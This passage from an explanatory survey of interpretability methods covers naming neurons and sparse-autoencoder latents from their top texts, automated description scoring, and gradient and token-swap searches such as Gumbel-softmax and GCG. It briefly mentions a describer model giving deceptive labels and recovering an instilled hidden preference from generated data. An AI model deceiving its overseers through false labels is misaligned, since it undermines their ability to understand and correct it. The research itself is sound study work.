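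Deletion did best overall, as expected in a test built around one indispensable example, but it was far from perfect. This is likely because models default to one rule when the examples are ambiguous. In one task, the output was either the letter at a certain position or the letter that differed from the rest. Without the decisive example, Gemma-2-2B was right 98 percent of the time when position was the correct rule and 0.5 percent when it wasn't. Each rule was correct for half of the questions, so removing the decisive example changed nothing in about half of them, and deletion ranked that example first only 56 percent of the time. In the letter-adding task, where the model's default was weaker, deletion succeeded 92 percent of the time.

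A score near zero is correct if the model would have given the same answer without the example, so the missed cases that Ye and colleagues treat as failures of deletion may not be failures. In such cases, the answer came from the model's preference for one rule. That preference is stored in the model's weights, so colouring the prompt cannot show it.

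## Reading a unit from the real texts that excite it

Word scores explain one text at a time. To find out what a unit responds to in general, researchers run the model over a large corpus and record the unit's activation $a_t(x)$ at every token $t$ of every passage $x$. They rank the passages by their highest activation,

$$A(x) = \max_t a_t(x),$$

keep the top ten or twenty, colour each token by its activation, and try to name what the coloured tokens or their passages have in common. The ranking affects what they see. A passage with one very strong token beats a passage in which the unit is moderately active from beginning to end, so a unit that follows the topic of a whole paragraph can look as if it responds to a single word.

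Coloured text had some early successes. Karpathy and colleagues (2015) studied networks of an older design that read text one character at a time, and found a cell that was active inside quotation marks and inactive outside them. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a similar network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. Running text helps readers check units like these because it shows where a unit switches off as well as where it is on, while a list of top passages mostly shows where it is on.

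### One BERT neuron, several meanings

A pattern in the top passages might belong to the corpus rather than the unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this with 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a special token to each text, and researchers often use the 768 numbers at that token's position after the last layer to represent the whole sentence. The study treated each of these numbers as a neuron and ranked the sentences by it, separately for each source. For neuron 221, three of the sources gave these results:

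| Source | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Quora | They ask what a song means, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" |
| Wikipedia question-answering | They report historical events and open with a date |
| Novels | A character takes out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie |

Anyone who had seen only the Quora list would have called this a song-title neuron, and with good reason.

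Two people judged each set of ten sentences to see how common this was. They knew the source but not whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Some of the top examples came from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers.

| Ten sentences from | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| The top of a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
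| A random selection | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four sources. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a unit's top sentences is not evidence that the unit is meaningful. In *Network Dissection*, by contrast, random mixtures of channels matched far fewer distinct labels than the channels themselves did.

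Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. One is that each source covers a narrow range of English, so narrow that a linear classifier could identify a sentence's source from the 768 numbers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation rises by 3 for a question about a song, by 2 for a date and by 1 for a character taking something out. If only Quora has song questions and only Wikipedia has dates, people reading the top sentences from each source would name the neuron differently, and each name would be true but incomplete.

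The second reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction are often neighbours and share a topic, whether or not the neuron responds to that topic. The study compared the distances among a unit's top sentences with the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more where people had seen a pattern (0.026) than where they had not (0.010). This supports the explanation, but because complete overlap would score 1, it doesn't show how much of the illusion the explanation accounts for.

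The third reason is that people see patterns that may not be there. One judge found 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

A few unusual sentences also ranked highly for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of Quora sentences filled 48 percent of all the top places. Leaving those sentences out did not remove the illusion.

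Some directions do have a stable meaning, but finding it requires looking beyond the sentences that activate them most. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single source, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of the neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. It happened in all four sources for 1.9 percent of pairs, compared with almost none by chance. For example, "quick" becomes steadily rarer in Quora questions as neuron 275 becomes more active, a trend that can't be seen from the ten questions that activate it most.

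The study is a good reason to be cautious about the method, but its results may not apply equally to every kind of unit. Its "neurons" are single entries in the running list of numbers, and feed-forward neurons or SAE latents might do better. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise on several corpora, which is sensible for any of these units.

### Descriptions written and scored by a language model

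GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 feed-forward neurons, too many for people to read one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the reading to GPT-4. It sees a neuron's top passages with the activation of each token and writes a short description. Then GPT-4, now acting as a *simulator*, sees only the description and some other passages, and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat a_t$:

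$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

where a bar marks an average. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for describing neurons with several meanings, still uses this score. In the following example with invented numbers, the description is "days of the week":

| | Monday | was | wet | Friday | in | June |
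|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The simulator predicted the same value for both days and missed the weak response to "June", but the score is still 0.93 because large activations dominate a correlation. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged.

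Most GPT-2 neurons scored badly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average of 0.15. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but said most of these were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. Descriptions written by people also scored poorly, though somewhat better than GPT-4's.

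A low score could come from a poor describer or from a unit that has no short description. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports an experiment that helps to separate the two. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe well. These scored 0.718 on average, while the layer's neurons scored 0.147. A large gain was likely because the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, but the result shows that GPT-4 could write high-scoring descriptions when a unit had a short description.

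Even descriptions with high scores often failed to match what activated the neuron. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that they counted at 0.8 or above. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. Only 64 percent of these examples activated the neuron. Of the texts the researchers collected that did activate the neuron, only 50 percent fitted the description. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and one described as responding to colour words did not respond to "magenta".

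Huang and colleagues also explain how a wrong description can get a perfect score. The score came from ten passages, five of them top examples and five random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005,$$

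so the description gets full marks about 99.5 percent of the time. Their own test is strict in other ways, since any activation above zero counts as active and a rare word counts as much as a common one. The descriptions would probably look better on ordinary text. Even so, a person who relied on one of them to predict the neuron's response to a new word would often be wrong.

### What changed with SAE latents

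An SAE latent is inactive almost everywhere, which changes what a description has to achieve. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the share of passages that activate a typical latent below 0.01 percent. They argue that a description should above all separate active passages from inactive ones, and that predicting exact values matters less. In their system, the model Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 active passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a description. Two of their tests have become common:

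- In *detection*, a language model uses the description to sort whole passages into active and inactive, as in the *Sparse Transformer* test.
- In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage carry marks, and the language model judges whether the marks are on the right tokens.

A description that names the right words but the wrong kind of context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so it is useful to run both. Both are also much cheaper than simulation. Scoring 100,000 latents with Llama cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. People's ratings of how well descriptions fitted passages correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

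SAE latents scored well above neurons on these tests. Keeping only the most active neurons at each token raised the neurons' scores, but they remained below the latents' scores. This is good evidence that a person or a language model can name latents more easily than neurons, though *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* found the difference to be small. One latent was hard to describe by its inputs but led the model to write words about reputation.

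Colouring the active tokens doesn't show the describing model what made them active. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, quote a description of the kind that often results: "variety of words on variety of topics". They work with *transcoders*, which are related to SAEs but imitate a feed-forward step instead of copying a state. Their method computes how much each earlier token contributed to the latent's activation through attention, then shows the describing model only the active token and the strongest contributors. One latent in the paper responds to things the text has already mentioned. Its active words differ from passage to passage, so the pattern is visible only when the earlier mentions are shown with them.

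The same method handles latents with several meanings. It groups the passages according to the earlier latents and attention steps that contributed to the activation, has a language model describe each group, and combines the descriptions. Two passages with similar wording can therefore end up in different groups if the latent's activations had different causes.

Newer systems also let the describing model run experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent drafts several hypotheses about a latent in Gemma 2 2B, then tests, refines and ranks them. This is closer to what a careful person would do than writing a single description from a fixed list of passages.

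### Scores that depend on the sample

Researchers use description scores to decide which latents to trust and which SAE designs are better. Both uses assume that repeating the procedure would give a latent a similar score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on roughly 250 latents in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that a latent's score under one condition doesn't help predict its score under another. The table gives Pythia's value first, then Apertus's.

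| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a description hardly changes its simulation or detection score, as one would hope, but drawing different passages from the same corpus changes nearly all the scores. Fuzzing, which agreed best with people's ratings in the earlier study, is also sensitive to wording.

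Averages hide how much the scores depend on the draw. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But for simulation and detection, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random choices would. The draw accounted for 59 percent of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7 percent. If a paper compares two designs using one draw, any difference it finds may therefore come from the sample rather than the designs. Similar descriptions don't show that the scores are stable, because descriptions from different draws resembled each other closely even when their scores did not.

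Part of the instability may come from small samples. Each corpus contained 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or about 320,000 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. Changing the corpus can also lower a score for a legitimate reason, since a latent for computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. That can't explain the low agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the random draw and reporting how far the scores agree, which takes little extra work and would reveal the most unstable scores.

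### Why a clean set of examples can mislead

A latent can have the wrong name even when its top passages all share one theme. One reason is that the corpus may contain too few of the texts that would reveal the mistake. In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, 15 percent of the latents in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B were never active, compared with only 1 percent on text closer to the model's training data. For the latents that were active, the corpus determined which of their meanings could appear.

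Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a latent that responds to two rare subjects, Socrates and Los Angeles. A describer that sees only the Socrates passages will call it a Socrates latent. If the test then uses randomly chosen text, that text will probably contain neither subject, and the incomplete description will get a perfect score by predicting "inactive" every time. A text written to excite the latent can expose the error.

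Texts without near misses lead to the opposite mistake, a name that is too broad. In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, Schulz and Fallows (2025) use a program to search for the single-token label (a word or part of a word) that best lets a language model predict where a unit is active. They tested it on artificial units whose correct labels they knew. For a unit that was active on mammals, the program chose "animal", because the training text contained few other animals and the broader label hardly worsened the predictions. After the researchers added more animals that weren't mammals, it chose "mamm", the beginning of "mammal". The program doesn't rely on a language model to invent the label, which might be useful if that model gave deceptive labels. So far it handles only single-token labels and simple units.

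Other errors arise when two features occur together in nearly every text. Several groups have looked for "reasoning" latents by choosing those that are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. Such solutions are also full of phrases like "Let's break down", so the chosen latents may be responding to the phrases instead. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each latent, they inserted a few of the words it responds to most into texts without any reasoning. In each combination, this raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the latents at least slightly.

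The researchers then examined 248 of the candidates that had not responded to inserted words. They had the language model Gemini 3 Pro propose what each latent detected and write two kinds of counterexample. The first kind was text without reasoning, meant to excite the latent to more than half of its maximum activation. The second was a paraphrase of one of the latent's top passages that kept the reasoning but was meant to push the activation below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini produced successful counterexamples of both kinds for every latent, and the procedure classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "We are given" or "I need to figure out".

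The penalty that keeps most latents inactive may favour such cues. Ma and colleagues consider an internal state with two parts: a cue that is the same in all reasoning, such as the word "wait", and a component that varies with content and phrasing. If the directions are orthogonal, the penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ moves each coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and sets smaller coefficients to zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a cue of strength 1 keeps a coefficient of 0.8. A varying component that is equally strong overall but spread evenly over 100 directions has a strength of 0.1 in each, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so it disappears.

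The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is part of the question. The counterexample test is also severe, because it gives a language model up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and many latents with useful names might fail it. Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many latents. Their results do show that a difference in activation between two kinds of text isn't enough to justify naming a latent after what the texts are about.

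Top passages also omit the weaker activations, which are usually far more numerous. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions based only on top passages with descriptions based on passages from the whole range of activation. Those based on top passages were concise and good at rejecting inactive passages, but they missed many weakly active ones, and missed more as the activation weakened. Those based on the whole range covered more of it but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A test that uses only top passages can't detect this difference in coverage, which may be why showing GPT-4 weaker examples seemed to make its descriptions worse in the GPT-2 study.

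To test a description across a latent's whole range of activation, Zhang and Wang give a language model the description and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of that range, and have it rank the passages by activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. They checked the test on 80 artificial latents, each with a correct description and a false one that swapped the strong and medium cases. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 latents, but for at most 22 on tests that only separate active from inactive passages.

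They then applied it to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs, and the language model found the right order a little under two thirds of the time. It did slightly worse on the latents that contribute the largest share of total activation, with 61.8 percent accuracy for the top quarter and 64.1 percent for the others. Two of the seven SAE designs did not show this gap. It was widest in the BatchTopK design, where accuracy rose steadily from 61.5 percent for the most dominant quarter to 69.9 percent for the least. In such an SAE, descriptions are least predictive for the latents that make up most of the model's internal state on a given text.

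## Why gradient ascent fails on words

A pixel can change from green to red through a series of intermediate colours, all of which an image network can process. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that no such series leads from the word "green" to the word "red". Gradient ascent therefore has no direct counterpart for text.

Gradient ascent can adjust embeddings instead of words, because embeddings can change gradually, but it usually ends far from the embedding of any real token. BERT, for example, has only 30,522 token embeddings in a space of 768 dimensions. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this method on a small text network. The optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the closest real word, on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point the same way and 0 means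 they are at right angles.

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that optimised inputs had an average cosine of 0.124 with the closest word. A researcher's blog post, *Language Model Features*, reasonably argues that cosines tend to be smaller when the lists of numbers are longer, so a low value doesn't by itself show that an embedding is far from every word. But the BERT study also gives cosines between pairs of words for comparison: 0.67 for "sofa" and "couch", 0.33 for "sofa" and "pillows", and 0.15 for "sofa" and "unit". On average, then, the optimised inputs were slightly less similar to the closest word than "sofa" is to "unit".

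A researcher could still round each optimised embedding to the nearest token and read the result. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) notes that the rounded tokens may barely activate the unit. The rounded text can also be unrelated to what the embeddings do, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) show in *Prompt Waywardness*. They optimised sequences of embeddings to make GPT-2 Large perform a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and added a penalty for distance from an unrelated text, such as the instructions for a different task. They tried 62 such texts on each of five tasks. On four of the tasks, the embeddings rounded to the chosen text with an average word overlap of at least 94 percent, and accuracy fell by 2 percent or less. Khashabi and colleagues looked for these mismatches deliberately, so ordinary ascent may not produce such misleading text,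 but the nearest words are still not good evidence of what a sequence of embeddings does.

Restricting the search to a smooth surface that passes through all the words isn't a promising fix either. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) counted how many tokens lie within a growing distance of each token. This count would grow regularly on a smooth surface without sharp bends, but in GPT-2 and three larger models it grew irregularly around some tokens.

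### Blending tokens and then choosing one

A *relaxation* replaces the choice of one token with a weighted blend of all of them, then gradually forces the blend to become a single token. The weights replace the single 1 in a one-hot vector. If the vector has 0.5 for "green" and 0.5 for "red", multiplying it by the embedding table gives the point halfway between their embeddings. Gradient ascent can adjust these weights because they can change by small amounts.

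Without restrictions, the weights can become negative or very large. The search therefore computes them with *softmax*, the function that a language model uses to turn scores into probabilities, which makes all the weights positive and their sum one. The weights may still end up spread over many tokens, and the model never saw such blends in training. A *temperature* $\tau$ controls how spread out they are. Lowering it raises each weight to a higher power, $1/\tau$, and rescales the results to sum to one. This table shows the effect on three tokens with invented weights:

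| Temperature | "lamp" | "desk" | "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The full method, *Gumbel-softmax*, also adds random noise. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, define the weight of token $v$ as

$$p_v = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_w \exp\big((\log \pi_w + g_w)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_v = -\log(-\log u_v),$$

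where $\pi_v$ is the token's weight before noise and cooling, and $u_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this form of noise, each token has the largest weight with probability $\pi_v$. In the example, "lamp" would lead in 60 percent of draws and "chair" in 10 percent, so the search also tries tokens other than its current favourite.

At a low temperature, the blend is close to a single token, but the gradients vary widely from one draw to the next. Raising the temperature steadies the gradients but makes the blend unlike any token. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and gradually lower it to a small value. When the method is used to generate text, the search ends by keeping the token with the largest weight at each position. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduced the same relaxation independently, explains that the main drawback is that the gradients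 are correct for blends but biased for the original problem of choosing among real tokens.

### A blend can beat every real token

A three-token vocabulary is enough to show how this bias can mislead the search. Suppose each token's embedding has two numbers, and the unit's activation is the smaller of the two.

| Input | Embedding | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 2) | 0 |
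| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| One third of each | (0.87, 0.87) | 0.87 |
| Half A, half B | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 90% A, 10% B | (1.8, 0.2) | 0.2 |

C is the only token that activates the unit by itself. At a high temperature, the search begins near an even blend of A, B and C. If C has weight $c$ and A and B share the rest equally, the activation is $1 - 0.4c$, so the search reduces C's weight to almost nothing. As the temperature falls, the search must settle on either A or B, and the activation drops to 0.

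C is unlikely to recover during the cooling. Suppose the weights have reached 0.9 for A, 0.099 for B and 0.001 for C. The activation is now about 0.2, a third of what C would give alone. But the gradient for a token's score is

$$\frac{p_v\,(s_v - \bar{s})}{\tau},$$

where $s_v$ is the rate at which the activation rises with that token's weight, and $\bar{s}$ is the weighted average of these rates. The rate is 2 for B and 0.6 for C, and B's weight is also 99 times larger. The gradient for B's score is therefore more than 400 times as large as the gradient for C's, and the search tries to return to the blend of A and B instead of moving to C.

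Rounding the even blend of A and B to the nearest embedding would have given C, which is 0.57 away from the blend, while A and B are both 1.41 away. In a real model, however, the nearest token is rarely the one that activates the unit most.

### Better than a corpus on a small network

Despite this weakness, the relaxation worked well in its first test on text. Poerner and colleagues used a network trained on 566,435 photo captions. One half predicts the next word of a caption, and the other half predicts visual features of the scene. Both halves use an older design that reads one word at a time. The researchers chose 160 output neurons at random and compared the best phrases in the corpus with phrases generated in several ways.

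Ascent on embeddings followed by rounding did worse than the corpus, as did two relaxations without noise and cooling. Gumbel-softmax did better than the corpus in both halves of the network, for output neurons and for groups of inner neurons, and the differences were far too consistent to be due to chance. These are three of the published examples, with activations in brackets (the misspellings come from the network's own dictionary):

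| Neuron | Best phrase in the corpus | Generated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| A visual feature | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.44) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.46) |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an (13.28) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.54) |
| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse (9.45) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.32) |

The generated phrases show things that the top phrases from the corpus don't. Captions are full of words like "a" and "and", so these words appear in the top phrases for visual neurons whether or not they matter. They rarely appear in the generated phrases for those neurons, which suggests that the visual half doesn't respond to them. The generated phrase for "umbrella" keeps "under an", so the half that predicts words does seem to use such words. The "race" neuron responds to motorbikes as well as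 horses, although its top phrase in the corpus mentions only horses. *Feature Visualization* claims the same advantage for generated images.

The evidence for this advantage is limited, because Poerner and colleagues assume that a higher activation means a better representation. Experiments on image networks give good reason to doubt that assumption, and nobody tested whether people could use these phrases to predict a neuron's activation on new captions. The output neurons that predict the next word were also an easy case, since we already know which word each one stands for. Without that knowledge, it would be hard to tell whether "fangs" and "raspberries" reflect something about the first neuron or are accidents of the search.

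### Unreliable results on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same relaxation to BERT. They started each run from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, so the search only had to improve on a sentence that already worked. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly became gibberish. Other runs never got back to the activation they had started with. Changing one word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but not every time. When the search could also change the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of BERT's input, it failed completely.

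When only one word can change, we can check the search by trying every token in the vocabulary. For one neuron, the best token was "hands", but the search gave it a very low weight and later ruled it out. In the end, the search could choose only among the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. We would expect this failure from the three-token example, but a single run can't show whether blending or noise caused it.

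Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but only weakly to the words with the most similar embeddings, none of which were among the thirty best tokens for that position. The gradient describes only how the activation changes near the current blend, so if "for" is an isolated peak, the gradient may not point towards it until the blend is almost there.

*Language Model Features* describes a similar check on the smallest GPT-2, where trying all 50,257 tokens takes about two seconds. For the first four units after the first layer, the best tokens were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View". A gradient search that applied a softmax at every step gave "cris", "Cola", "Cass" and "Holt" instead. The search missed all four, but the best tokens wouldn't tell a person much about these units either. Better searches therefore solve only part of the problem, and they are still hard to build. *ADAPT* (Cardoso,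 Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes the search as highly prone to local minima, which are inputs that no small change improves.

### Inputs that no longer have to be words

Baeumel and colleagues dropped the requirement that the search end at a real token. They sampled 77 neurons from the outputs of each of BERT's 12 layers, 924 in total, and optimised a one-word input for each neuron. Each input was a weighted combination of the 30,522 tokens, and the weights could take any value, including negative ones. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. The best real word for each neuron, found by trying them all, produced an average of 1.28, or 3 percent as much. For 99.7 percent of the neurons, the word closest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

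Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not stand for words, and that words are unfaithful explanations of them. The large gap in activation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Unrestricted ascent on images also reaches very high activations with noise, and Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs may be adversarial in the same way. An activation of 42.5 on an input that never occurs in practice is little evidence of what the neuron does when BERT processes text, so the 3 percent doesn't measure how much of a neuron's role words can explain.

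Their second experiment is more informative, because it shows that the method can find a word under the right conditions. For each of 100 words, they picked the neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum over the vocabulary. They then optimised one input for the group's average activation. This is somewhat circular, as they point out, because they used the word to choose the neurons that were meant to lead back to it. With ten neurons, the word closest to the optimised input was never the intended one. With 100 neurons it was the intended word in 48 percent of cases, and with 250 in 67 percent.

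The two experiments together show that the activation of one neuron isn't enough to determine a word, while the activations of a few hundred often are. This supports the conclusion that words are distributed over many neurons, but it doesn't rule out that some neurons respond mainly to one word, because gradient ascent on a single activation could move the input away from any real word even for such a neuron. The study used only one-word inputs, so it could not detect neurons that respond to phrases or context. It also tested only single entries in a layer's output, not feed-forward neurons or SAE latents.

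### Reconstructing a text is easier than exciting a unit

Bäuerle and Wexler also got better results, especially in the early layers, when they used many activations at once. They passed a sentence through BERT and saved all the activations of one layer. Then they started from a random sentence of the same length and used the relaxation to reproduce the saved activations. In some layers, "duties", "include" and "sites" came back as "interests", "reflect" and "venues", which nearly preserve the meaning. But "for", "and" and commas turned into seemingly random words fairly early, which Bäuerle and Wexler attribute to how little these tokens contribute to the meaning of the sentence.

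The success suggests that the relaxation itself can work. Reconstruction is easier because a layer supplies hundreds of numbers for every token, and we know that at least one real sentence produces exactly those numbers. When we maximise a single unit, we have only one number to go by and don't know how high a real sentence could push it.

Reconstruction can succeed because different texts almost certainly lead to different internal states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later proved this for language models whose attention reaches only backwards. The paper's algorithm recovers a text one token at a time. It uses gradients to decide which real tokens to try first, and moves on to the next position when one of them reproduces the saved state. In a test on GPT-2, it recovered every token of 100 texts, each 20 tokens long, in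 an average of 28 seconds per text. An older gradient method, designed to find approximate prompts, recovered none of them.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, let each embedding move freely and test real tokens only at the end. They recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token texts exactly when they tested up to 2,000 of the nearest tokens at each position, and 97.5 percent when they tested up to 10,000 and ran twice as many steps. So even with an exact target, the nearest token was often the wrong one. The most frequent failures were "the", "and", "of" and commas, whose embeddings are crowded together, so a tiny error can select a neighbour. Crowding might also explain why BERT's connecting words were hard to reconstruct. If so, the failure to reconstruct them would be weak evidence about their importance to the model.

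The search can fail even when a real text could reach the target. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) instructed the language model Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then searched for an instruction that made those numbers as predictable as possible. The average surprise per token was 0.410 with the original instruction and 0.523 with none. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation reached 0.452, but the instructions it found were gibberish and did not name the animal in any of 20 runs. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made the instructions more fluent but raised the surprise to 0.558, which is worse than using no instruction.

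Hu and colleagues had more success when they optimised free embeddings and did not round them. They put the embeddings in place of the instruction, asked the same model to state its instructions in words, and kept the sentences that best predicted the numbers. This method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. They were looking for an instruction that explains a dataset, not an input that excites a unit, but their result shows that an optimised embedding can contain a readable message even when its nearest tokens do not. The model's wording still needs checking because it can include invented details. In a related experiment on data selected to encourage flattery, one recovered instruction included unrelated text about carbohydrates.

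## Searching for exciting texts token by token

A search that adjusts embeddings or blends of tokens has to convert its result back into words, which can lose much of the activation. Another approach changes the tokens directly. It starts from a random or ordinary text, swaps one token for another, and keeps the new text if the unit becomes more active. Every text it tries is a possible input to the model, so no activation is lost in conversion.

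With a text of 12 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 600,000 possible swaps, and testing each one takes a separate run of the model. The search therefore uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try.

### Ranking the swaps with a gradient

Since an embedding is a one-hot vector multiplied by a table, one backward pass gives a gradient for every entry of the one-hot vector, including the zeros for tokens that aren't in the text. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at position $i$, where the text currently has token $u$. The estimated change from putting token $v$ there instead is

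$$\Delta_i(u \to v) \approx g_i \cdot (e_v - e_u),$$

where $e_u$ and $e_v$ are the embeddings of the two tokens.

The estimate assumes that the activation keeps changing at its present rate all the way from one embedding to the other, which is rarely true over such a distance. *Greedy Coordinate Gradient*, or GCG, therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist the most promising swaps. It picks a random batch from the shortlist, runs the model on each altered text and keeps the best one, then computes a new gradient and repeats. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes these steps and uses the search to find a text that matches a picture.

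The three-token vocabulary on which the blended search failed shows why the trial runs matter. The embeddings are A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (0.6, 0.6), and the unit's activation is the smaller of an embedding's two numbers. If the text is currently A, the activation is 0 and the gradient is (0, 1), because only raising the second number would increase the activation.

| Swap | Estimated change | Real change |
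|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2.0 | 0 |
| A to C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The estimate ranks B above C, but only C activates the unit by itself. A search that tries both swaps finds C. A search that shortlists only one token would try B, get no increase in activation and stay at A.

Cardoso and colleagues measured how good the estimates are for 50 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. They took texts from earlier searches and tried 64 new swaps on each, drawn from a shortlist of the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. A token near the top of the shortlist was hardly more likely to raise the activation than one near the bottom, but the largest gains came disproportionately from the top.

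They also tried 64 tokens to which the model gave a high probability at that point in the text. Many of the tokens that helped had poor gradient estimates, so a search that relied on the gradient alone would rarely try them. Those with the worst estimates were mostly punctuation and formatting. Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates did help more often, so the gradient is a useful but rough guide.

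Chance also strongly affects the outcome. In a test on 50 latents chosen to be mostly difficult, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting text. The best and worst results typically differed by 20 percent of the latent's highest activation in a corpus. Starting from text that a language model had written gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62 percent of comparisons.

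### Adding a penalty for unnatural text

GCG usually ends with gibberish, because nothing in its objective favours ordinary language. *Fluent dreaming for language models* adds a penalty for unnatural text in a method called *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization*, or EPO. It looks for a text $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

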